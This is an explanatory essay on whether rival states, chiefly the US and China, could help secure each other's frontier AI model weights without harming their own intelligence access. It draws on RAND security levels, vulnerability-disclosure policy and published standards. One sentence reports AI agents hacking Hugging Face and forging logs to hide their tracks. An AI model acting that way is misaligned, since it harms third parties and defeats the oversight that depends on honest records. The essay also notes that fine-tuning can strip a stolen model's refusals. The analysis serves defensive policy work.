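# Which forms of AI security help rival states could exchange without helping or blinding each other's spies

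## Why rivals might help secure each other's AI, and why their intelligence services object

AI security assistance is anything one state or its companies do that helps another state protect its AI systems, such as publishing a guide or installing equipment. Allies give each other such help fairly readily. It is less natural between rivals, because each side's spies exploit the weaknesses that the help would remove. But the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, could do great damage in the hands of criminals or terrorists whom neither rival controls, so a state that fears those people has some reason to care how well its rival guards its laboratories. The problem is sharpest for the United States and China, the two leading builders of such models. Nuclear security offers a precedent of sorts. From the early 1990s, American specialists helped Russia guard its warheads and fissile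 material, while the United States and Russia continued to spy on each other.

### Model weights and their theft

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust them over weeks or months, until the model does well at predicting text and at other tasks. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying for the chips, data or researchers used to develop it.

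A thief who steals a model's weights saves the cost of training it and can also escape the owner's safeguards. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for customers who keep making them, and close their accounts. The company cannot monitor or cut off someone running a stolen copy, and further training on a fairly small set of examples can remove the refusals. The owner cannot get the weights back and may never learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. The thief still needs a good deal of hardware to run a frontier model, but a gang that could never afford to train one might be able to afford to rent the machines to run it.

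Politicians also use "stealing" to mean distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from Fable, a model built by the American company Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that the accusation was of distillation. A distiller can question the model as any customer does and collect the answers without access to the weights, so better server-room security doesn't prevent distillation.

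Protecting weights from theft matters only when a developer doesn't publish them. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observed that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers were moving towards publishing their best models, while the American frontier laboratories mostly published weaker ones. By that description, most of the models held back were American. China would have more weights to protect if Beijing came to think its companies' strongest models too dangerous to publish.

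### The range of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, sorts possible thieves into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend, and defines a security level to match each. A laboratory at a given level can probably hold off thieves of that class and every class below it. Level 1 is enough against an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and level 2 against a professional hacker working opportunistically for some weeks with up to $10,000. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees, with resources roughly equal to ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. Level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state services, with a hundred people, a year and $10 million. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority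 operations of the most capable states, with a thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of anything public. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of any AI company's reach at the time, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

For rivals, the gap that matters on this scale is between level 3 and level 5. In principle, American advisers could help a Chinese laboratory reach level 3, which would keep out gangs and terrorists, while the best American intelligence operations could still get in.

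In practice the gap is less reassuring than it looks. An intelligence service won't spend a billion dollars on an operation when a cheap one will work, so it loses something whenever a rival fixes even elementary mistakes. The scale is also based on human labour, and AI has begun to do some of that work. OpenAI and outside researchers reported that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 and forged logs to try to hide their tracks. No criminal had sent them, but a criminal group with a comparable model might be able to do the work of a much larger staff. To keep such a group out, a laboratory would need defences closer to those that stop a state.

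### Two interests that pull apart

Hackers who attack infrastructure and people who want help with a biological weapon threaten both the United States and China, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists both among the risks that led the two governments to hold talks. Washington worries in particular about a future Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, according to a source whom Reuters quoted before the September talks. Part of the worry is that the Chinese state would use the model, which security assistance can't prevent. But somebody could also steal the model from its Chinese developer, so the United States has an interest in better Chinese security. China has the same interest in American security, since a stolen American model would work as well against Chinese power stations as against American ones.

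The difficulty of attributing attacks is another reason for rivals to help secure each other's AI. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. LaRoche had runaway agents in mind, but the question is at least as hard to answer when a gang attacks Chinese targets with a stolen American model. Chinese investigators would find that the attack came from an American system, and the American government would be asking them to believe that it had lost control of it.

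But each government also wants to get into the other's laboratories. It wants to know how far ahead or behind the rival is, what the rival's armed forces plan to do with the models, and perhaps how to copy them. Werbach thinks neither country is likely to give up dangerous uses of AI such as finding unknown software flaws, recruiting agents by machine persuasion and disrupting an enemy's AI. These are useful to a state even though they threaten it when a hostile state does them. An intelligence service that expects its rival to keep such tools will go on wanting to see them.

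Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to stop spying on the other's AI laboratories. The closest they came was a September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict espionage for national security. Frontier model weights are both commercial property and a national security target, so an intelligence service could claim a national security purpose for stealing them.

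*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former American officials that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is probably true, and it may be the right thing to tell a sceptical Congress, but Chinese officials can also read it and could see the talks as a way to spy on them.

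Espionage has not stopped talks between the US and China. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after the *New York Times* reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the affair had compromised company secrets. Trump and Xi met within days. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two leaders had not discussed the matter. The suspicion remained unproven, and it concerned a chip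 company rather than the theft of a model, but the episode suggests that the two governments continue to make and deny such accusations while keeping them out of their talks.

Intelligence services have a more specific reason to object to security assistance than to talks, because fixing a flaw shuts out everyone who uses it. If a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service both rely on the same flaw in a rival's systems, the service loses its own access by helping the rival fix it. To give good advice, the service may also have to show how it protects its own side's systems, or hint at what it knows about the rival's. The recipient may worry too, because an adviser who learns enough about a laboratory to protect it also learns a good deal about how to break in.

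### Where official talks stood in December 2026

Governments have so far talked about AI in general terms. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons needs to stay under human control. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI, the first of Trump's second term (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). By early September the American side wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and to complain about distillation. According to one of Reuters' sources, it had also suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the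 two countries could notify each other of AI incidents.

The two governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Both said the body would exchange views on risks and benefits, and both mentioned a channel for AI incidents without defining an incident. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, like the Cold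 War hotline, that make rivals less opaque to each other.

Bessent added detail to the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to share "best practices" on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, and warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

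Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Three days earlier Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced American chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The two sides agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, but its scope and operation were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent announced the next day that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That may prove the most important outcome of the meeting, but no written statement contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

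It is also unclear whether officials held the November session of the Dialogue as a separate meeting, because the reports from Shenzhen describe an exchange between the leaders. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The announced agenda therefore covers testing, human control and incident alerts. As of early December, neither government had announced plans to add the security of model weights. The closest suggestion came from the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text on incidents would count "a stolen model" as one. If it did, the talks would come to cover weight security indirectly, because a government that has to report a theft will soon be asked how the thief got in. An exchange on testing leads there more slowly. A test shows what a model can do, not who can copy it, but two governments that agree a model is dangerous at least agree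 on why it should be guarded. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve such discussions, but considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Five forms of help

Rivals can help secure each other's AI without waiting for a treaty, and some of this help requires no agreement. It can take five forms, from measures that involve no contact between the two sides to one side's engineers working on the other's machines.

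1. Published standards and guidance, such as the RAND report, which either side can read and apply without speaking to the other.
2. Technical advice and training, in which specialists from one country teach general methods to specialists from the other.
3. Lessons and warnings from incidents, which one side passes on after a break-in or a near miss of its own.
4. Joint audits and inspections, in which visitors from one side check how well the other protects its models.
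5. Hands-on hardening, in which engineers from one side repair or equip particular systems that belong to the other.

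## What a state gives away when it helps a rival

Suppose state A helps its rival, state B, protect an AI laboratory. A's intelligence service may object that the help reveals too much or closes off a way to spy on the laboratory, and others may object that it strengthens B's AI. A can suffer any of these losses without the others, but people who argue about cooperation with rivals often treat them as one risk to national security.

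### Disclosure cost and access cost

A state that gives security help to a rival, or accepts it from one, can reveal information about its own defences or about what it knows of the rival's.

Advisers reveal something about defences at home because people tend to recommend what they use. If American engineers recommend a certain alarm to a Chinese laboratory, Chinese intelligence officers can guess that American laboratories have something similar and start looking for ways around it. The harm depends on the measure. A good encryption method stays strong when everyone knows how it works, as long as the keys stay secret, but a hidden alarm is much less useful once an intruder knows where it is. Guest and Williams (2024) drew a similar line in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They thought rivals could discuss ways to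 stop AI spreading to others if knowing the details of a measure did not make it easier to bypass, but that details of how developers secure model weights might fail that test.

Advice can also reveal what the adviser knows about the recipient. If A warns B that a server in its laboratory is badly set up, B's officers will ask how A knows. The answer may be an employee, a tapped line or a program that A's spies planted. Intelligence services call these their sources and methods, and protect them above any single piece of information because a hidden source can keep supplying more. An interview with Gaudion (2026) for the US Army War College's *War Room* describes the old dilemma of whether to act on information and risk exposing its source, or accept the immediate harm and keep the information coming.

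When state A helps its rival B protect its systems, A can lose offensive access, meaning the working ways into B's systems that A's intelligence services hold or could obtain. This can happen without A revealing anything about its spying. If A publishes an excellent security guide and B's engineers follow it, A's spies may be locked out although B has learnt nothing about them. Help can also reveal A's spying without reducing its access. If A warns B of a hole in a server that B switched off last month, A loses no way in, but B learns that A had been looking.

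Help can also improve the rival's AI itself. Help with weight security probably does this less than research on making models behave well, because securing the weights does little for a model's abilities. But a laboratory that trusts its security may be more willing to build a model it would otherwise have thought too dangerous to keep.

Help also exposes the recipient, because B has to tell its advisers which machines hold the weights, who can reach them and how quickly the guards respond. A's service might gain more access from these explanations than it loses from the repairs, which gives B good reason to refuse help. Even a request for help can reveal something. Guest and Williams point out that when a developer suddenly tightens its precautions, outsiders may conclude that its models have become more dangerous. They mention strong security around weights as a precaution that outsiders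 would otherwise find hard to observe.

### Only the marginal effect counts

A should count only the losses that its help causes, so a disclosure matters only if B did not already know it. Guest and Williams apply this to research, and think that experts who discuss only published work add little to what a rival could learn anyway. But B can still learn something from the choice of what to discuss. Products have many publicly known flaws, and if A's experts urge B to deal with one first, B learns which one they take seriously.

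When A helps B fix a flaw, A loses only the access it would otherwise have kept. A can roughly estimate this loss by multiplying the value of a year's access by the number of years the help takes away. If a flaw would have stayed open for five more years and B closes it next month on A's advice, A loses nearly five years of access. If the product's maker was going to repair the flaw in three months, A loses two months. A year's access is worth less if A's intelligence service can get the same information another way.

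Judging by one RAND study, an intelligence service that gives up a newly found flaw should expect to lose several years of access. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of tools for exploiting zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the maker of the product, and put the average life of such a flaw at 6.9 years. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted a decade or more and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs disappeared faster than others, so a service had little basis for guessing which of its own would last. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within a year at only 5.7 per cent, though the collection was small and possibly untypical.

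The figures date from a time when people found flaws slowly, by hand. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the reported number of flaws found by AI was still in single or double digits through most of 2025. Then Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500. Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, even calls every store of code that people rely on "a liability with a clock on it". If he is right, secret flaws will not last as long, and A gives up less by reporting one, especially to a frontier laboratory that can search its own code with its own models. However, flaws still have to be repaired once they are found, and new software brings new flaws.

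American spies have long preferred access that nobody else could use, an approach they call "nobody but us". Ben Buchanan, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, argued that this approach was ending because adversaries had become more sophisticated and technology companies now encrypt more by default. Where such access survives, closing it doesn't protect against criminals, who could not have used it. A flaw that criminals could find is more urgent to close, and A's spy service was less likely to keep it for long. So, at least for software flaws, the help that protects most against thieves may take fairly little access away from spies.

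American officials already have to make such estimates. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) governs how agencies handle the zero-days they discover. Officials from ten departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency, decide whether to tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw, or to keep it for a time for uses such as spying. They consider how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, whether they could get the same result another way, how likely an attacker is to discover it, and whether telling the maker would reveal sources or methods. If they keep the flaw, they review the decision every year. They are expected to tell the maker in most cases.

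### What makes help costly

Specific help reveals more about the state giving it than general help does. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give a nuclear example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early links were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about American weapons. The researchers also think that rivals can draw up common AI protocols at little risk if they stick to what both sides already know, but that the risk may grow as the protocols become more detailed.

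If information is already public, A reveals much less by sharing it, but the risk to its spies' access falls by a smaller amount. Once a maker has announced a flaw, A reveals nothing by describing it. But many users never install the repair, so a reminder about an old flaw can shut A's spies out of a laboratory that would have stayed open to them for a long time. For this reason, officials applying the American policy ask what share of systems will remain unrepaired for more than a year, or for good.

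Whether the two sides use the same technology also matters. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, kept secret some flaws in network security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which protect many American as well as foreign organisations. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* concludes that the agency probably did not break the president's rules by doing so, but almost certainly went against his intent. When both sides depend on a product, A's companies also gain from a repair, which offsets some of the access A's spies lose. But A cannot safely warn B until A's companies have repaired their own copies, because the warning would tell B's spies how to get in. Attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the repaired version with the old one.

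If only B uses the product, the repair does not protect A's own companies, and A loses whatever access the flaw gave its spies. A would also find it harder to give an innocent explanation for the warning, since its engineers had no ordinary reason to study the product.

Close contact tends to increase all of these risks. Some security skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down, so teams may need to work side by side to pass it on. Each side then notices things that are not on the agenda, such as which questions the visitors ask and which doors their hosts keep shut. Spies also get a chance to approach the specialists. Guest and Williams set this last problem aside when they sorted topics for discussion, and said they would welcome analysis of it by others. A topic they rate as low risk may therefore be riskier to discuss in person than their rating suggests.

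### One fault, reported in different ways

These losses are easier to compare in a single case. Suppose B's laboratory keeps its weights behind a gateway, a program that checks who may open the files, and a fault lets an outsider skip the check. A's spies know about the fault, and A's government wants to keep criminals away from the weights.

A could give B general advice, such as keeping the weights on as few machines as possible, installing updates promptly and requiring two people to approve any copying. B's service would learn almost nothing from this, since public guides contain similar advice, although it might wonder why A chose this moment. The advice may not remove the fault, because there is no update to install if the gateway's maker hasn't heard of it. Requiring two people to approve copying could still help, because an intruder who got past the gateway would have more trouble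 leaving with the weights. A's spies would have the same trouble, and B would not know that A had lost anything.

A could instead name a fault that is already public. For example, A might tell B that its laboratory's gateway still runs a version with a fault that the maker announced and repaired in the spring. B's service could have read about the fault, but the warning reveals that A knows which version the laboratory runs. If the gateway faces the internet, that gives little away, because anyone can scan for old versions. If it sits deep inside the laboratory's network, B's officers will suspect an informant or an earlier break-in and begin to search. A can avoid much of this by sending the same notice to every user of the product. A still loses its way in, but if B's engineers would have installed the update by the autumn, it loses only a few months of access.

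A reveals far more when it discloses a fault that only it knew about. B's engineers can search old records for signs that somebody used the fault, and may discover when A's spies came in, what they copied and which tools they left behind. B's service can then look for the same tools in ministries and military networks that have nothing to do with AI, so A may lose access in places it never meant to help protect. B also learns something about how good A's specialists are at finding faults. B's spies can use the fault against other users of the gateway, including companies in A's own country, until those users repair it. And B may distrust the help, since a repair from a rival's spies might give them a new way in.

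The American policy allows halfway measures. Officials can pass on advice that reduces the danger without disclosing the flaw, or tell the maker indirectly. In this example, A could advise B to take the gateway's administration page off the network, which might stop the attack but would show capable engineers where to look. Or A could get word to the maker, who would send a repair to every customer. Once B's laboratory installed the repair, it would be as safe as if A had warned it directly, and A would have lost the same access, but B's service would have no particular reason to think that A had been inside. However, A needs a maker it can talk to, and a Chinese laboratory may well use a Chinese gateway.

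### Earlier attempts to sort cooperation by risk

Earlier research on which kinds of cooperation are safe for rivals focused more on AI safety research and expert talks than on security assistance. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or advance the rival's capabilities relative to one's own. It could expose sensitive information, such as details of infrastructure that a cyberattack might hit. And it could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in software the two sides build together.

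They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
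|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are rated the least risky because the partners mostly write down what both already know, and nobody touches the other's systems. With verification, a partner might plant a backdoor that later lets it fake compliance, though Bucknall and colleagues think the two sides could reduce that risk by developing the tools in the open and paying people to find bugs. Infrastructure is riskier because a rival can put shared computers to other uses. Evaluations of dangerous abilities are also riskier because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and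 a rival who learns their technique can use it to get more out of its own models. The ratings are judgements, and the researchers did not try to weigh them against the benefits of cooperating or conclude that rivals should avoid the two riskier areas.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary by Karson Elmgren, divides topics more simply, into technical and non-technical. Elmgren wants American and Chinese specialists to start talking now, because earlier contact between experts helped Washington and Moscow cooperate on permissive action links, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. But technical safety work can also strengthen a rival's AI. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave as they wish, and the Chinese Communist Party could use the same method to train in its own ideology. A rival could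 also turn a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks into training for such attacks. Elmgren therefore prefers subjects such as risk management, incident reporting, and "red lines", the levels of dangerous ability that call for more concern. On some of these subjects the United States could learn from China, whose AI rules already required some form of incident reporting.

Elmgren also worries that sharing AI safeguards, or "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations to move faster. China might put more trustworthy AI into weapons or vital services sooner, while it was still not reliable enough. Elmgren concedes that non-technical cooperation could have this effect too. American officials similarly feared that better control over launches might lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall danger. This is weak evidence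 because it shows only what officials feared, not what happened. Better weight security might lead a laboratory to take on riskier projects, but strict controls on who can reach the weights also tend to slow its researchers down.

One objection is that China's researchers will discover most of the same secrets anyway. This applies the marginal measure to the strength of the rival's AI, and Elmgren accepts much of the objection. But a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The disagreement is therefore over how long secrecy delays the rival and how much that delay matters. A has to think about its access in the same way.

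Whether help is technical is a poor guide to how much access the helper loses, however. Advice to vet staff more carefully is hardly technical, but A's service could lose its best informant by giving it. A detailed engineering talk about a product that B no longer uses might not reduce A's access at all.

"Track II" dialogues are unofficial meetings between private citizens of different countries. Brookings (2026), which runs one with Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Guest and Williams looked for topics for such dialogues that would neither spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI nor reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI already is. They favoured developers' best practices, regulation, possible international institutions and published research on risks. They thought it safer to share methods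 for testing whether a model can escape human control than methods for testing whether it can help build a weapon, because a rival could more easily turn the weapons knowledge against the country that shared it. They warned that almost any topic becomes riskier when participants draw on unpublished work.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This helps in choosing a subject that both sides will want to discuss, but it doesn't show what either side would give away in the discussion.

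None of these researchers counts the access a state's own spies lose when it helps a rival. Bucknall and colleagues come nearest when they discuss the chance to do harm, but they consider only the access a partner gains. The omission is understandable, because safety research seldom cuts off access that spies are using, and outside researchers can't know what access spies have. For security assistance, though, counting lost access could change the ranking. Protocols have the lowest rating in every column of the table, yet a protocol for guarding weights would shut out A's spies along with the thieves, and the better it worked, the more access A would lose.

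The American policy on vulnerabilities takes lost access into account, but officials couldn't simply apply it to a rival. They use it to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw, and its list of questions doesn't include whether the United States might gain from a rival's laboratory being safer. It also excludes weaknesses caused by poor configuration, such as a system left open for convenience, and those are probably the first an adviser would notice in a badly guarded laboratory.

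## Openly published standards and guidance

Unlike an adviser who notices a badly configured system in a rival's laboratory, the writer of a public guide doesn't have to decide whether to mention it. If state A publishes advice to search for stray copies of model weights, state B's engineers can search their own laboratory without B's spies learning whether A's spies had already found any.

Publication reveals the least of the five forms of help. B's spies can already read whatever A has published, so A reveals nothing more by recommending it to B's engineers. A standard also describes what laboratories ought to do, which may differ from what any of them does. And publication requires no visits, so B doesn't have to show A its machines or explain where its weights are.

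A state gives something away when it first publishes guidance, because good guidance comes from people who know real defences. For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. A Chinese analyst might guess that some American company already used the measures in the report, but could not tell which company, and the experts disagreed often enough to make even that guess unreliable.

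### What a rival can safely know

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and take it to mean that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The advice is practical because many people have to know a design and replacing it is slow, while a key is short and easy to change.

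Much of what protects model weights still works when a thief knows about it. For level 3, RAND suggests letting researchers run their own programs on the weights only on a server that sends out no more than, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. A thief who knew that limit would still need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model. A partial or compressed copy might be good enough to steal, so RAND recommends assuming that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. Copying a tenth would still take about 29 years. Similarly, a thief who knows that two people must approve any copying still has to recruit or deceive both.

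Alarms work less well against people who know their details. If the security team investigates anyone who moves more than a certain amount of data in a day, a disloyal employee who knows the amount can move slightly less every day. A honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, works only on intruders who think it is real. RAND recommends not telling most employees which honeypots are in use, though it adds that many experts think honeypots don't work. At level 4, it also recommends using monitoring systems that most employees cannot see and treating details of how the laboratory protects its weights as sensitive.

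Even so, a laboratory needn't hide that it monitors people. RAND wants employees to know that somebody is watching how they interact with the weights, because knowing may deter them. The laboratory can even disclose how often it makes random checks, as long as it keeps the selection secret. An employee who knows that the security team reviews one session in twenty still can't tell which one.

### RAND's report as a specimen

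RAND's report lists 38 ways to get at model weights, sorted into nine groups and ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff and sending in soldiers. It estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. By these estimates, eight of the methods are probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for state services. The report also sets out the measures a laboratory needs to reach each of five security levels.

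At RAND's security level 3, no more than 100 people may run their own programs on the weights through a restricted channel, no more than 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may copy them. The security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and production systems should receive critical updates within a week. Level 4 calls for about 100 security staff and four independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail. Level 5 calls for eight layers. RAND doesn't describe how any particular company protects its weights.

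The report is also limited to the theft of model weights. It leaves out the protection of training data, source code and model design, as well as sabotage, misuse by paying customers, what to do after a theft, and what governments could contribute. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects security teams to adapt them.

RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, differed over details of level 3, and disagreed much more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. This is convenient for rivals, since the advice most useful against criminals is also the advice on which experts agree most.

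### What has followed

Since 2024, American guidance has become more detailed and has focused more on the strongest attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for level 5, written by members of a non-profit task force with contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that laboratories could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, inside rooms built to the rules American intelligence agencies use to protect their own secrets.

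The American government has started with lower levels of security. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's standards body, reviews threats to the computers in AI data centres and offers basic remedies, such as logging customers' queries to help operators spot distillation. The draft leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and suppliers to a separate project, and a security framework for the whole data centre is still in progress. A workshop agenda that NIST (2026) published the same month included a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", which suggests that RAND was turning its level 3 list into something more formal. A level 3 standard would be more natural to share with a rival than a level 5 one.

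The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Later that year, ETSI, a European standards body whose members include the Chinese company Huawei, based a technical specification on it. ETSI has also set security requirements for the computing platforms that host AI. These are meant to protect models and data during training and use, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

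China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version lists the theft of a model's parameters as a risk. A Chinese national standard for generative AI services has been in force since November 2025, but it mostly covers training data and the content models may generate. Neither document explains how to guard weights in nearly as much detail as RAND does.

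At present, Chinese laboratories probably have more to gain from American guidance than American laboratories have from Chinese guidance, but useful research also comes from China. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect a model even from the computer they are plugged into, which current commercial chips don't fully do. One of the two approaches they find promising comes from research on Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips.

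### Writing a standard together

Rivals could go further and write a standard jointly. Bucknall and colleagues propose international work on standards for weight security, including ways to encrypt very large sets of weights and common specifications for the hardware that would hold them. They say each developer's own measures must stay confidential, so partners should share only high-level protocols and take care not to expose flaws in existing systems.

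Openly published AI security standards have a precedent in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store keys and use them to encrypt data. It sets out what a module must do, for example when someone tampers with it, while each country and manufacturer keeps its own designs. The United States adopted the ISO requirements for its own standard in 2019, and China drew on them for its national one. The level 5 draft, a very demanding American text, relies on the US standard for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and so relies partly on the ISO standard too.

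The precedent is encouraging, but it makes the idea look slightly more promising than it is. Kerckhoffs's principle works best for cryptography, and many companies around the world make and buy cryptographic modules, so a common standard is commercially useful. Only a few laboratories hold unpublished frontier weights, and much of the protection for those weights also depends on staff and alarms, which are harder to discuss openly.

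States and companies also use standards bodies to get ahead of each other. Bucknall and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. They argue that Chinese participants pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that the agreement in practice gives Chinese organisations cover to impose those standards on foreign companies. They regard this as an exception and think the most influential bodies still work well.

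A security standard could favour one side's companies or, worse, contain a deliberate weakness. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which ISO also adopted. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen the method's constants might be able to do this. In 2013 newspapers reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Chinese engineers therefore have good reason to be wary of American standards. Open review found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year, but NIST did not withdraw the method until 2014.

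Rivals can lower this risk by agreeing on outcomes and letting each side choose its own products and ciphers. China would not have to trust an American encryption device to adopt the goal that nobody can copy weights quickly. Bucknall and colleagues also expect governments to agree more easily on outcomes than on actions. But agreed outcomes would help an inexperienced laboratory much less than RAND's lists do.

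### What spies lose when a rival follows good advice

A public guide takes access away from A's spies only if B's laboratories act on it, and publishing advice often changes little by itself. RAND gives several examples of people who failed to install freely available fixes. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam criminals extorted money using flaws identified from 2010 to 2012. A break-in at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a software flaw that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. If security companies can be this slow, American intelligence services shouldn't expect to lose their access to Chinese laboratories because NIST publishes a document.

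Keeping the guidance private would probably not preserve that access for long. American companies, their suppliers and their contractors all need the guidance, and if NIST circulated it privately to that many people, copies would probably reach Chinese intelligence soon. China also has agencies that know how to defend secrets against foreign states and can advise its laboratories.

Publication may matter most to laboratories that have little contact with their own intelligence services. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain tools that well-funded states use, or assumed that they couldn't work. A Chinese start-up might learn of these tools from RAND before the Chinese government explained them. It would also learn how to resist the NSA, which is much more than it needs to keep out criminal gangs.

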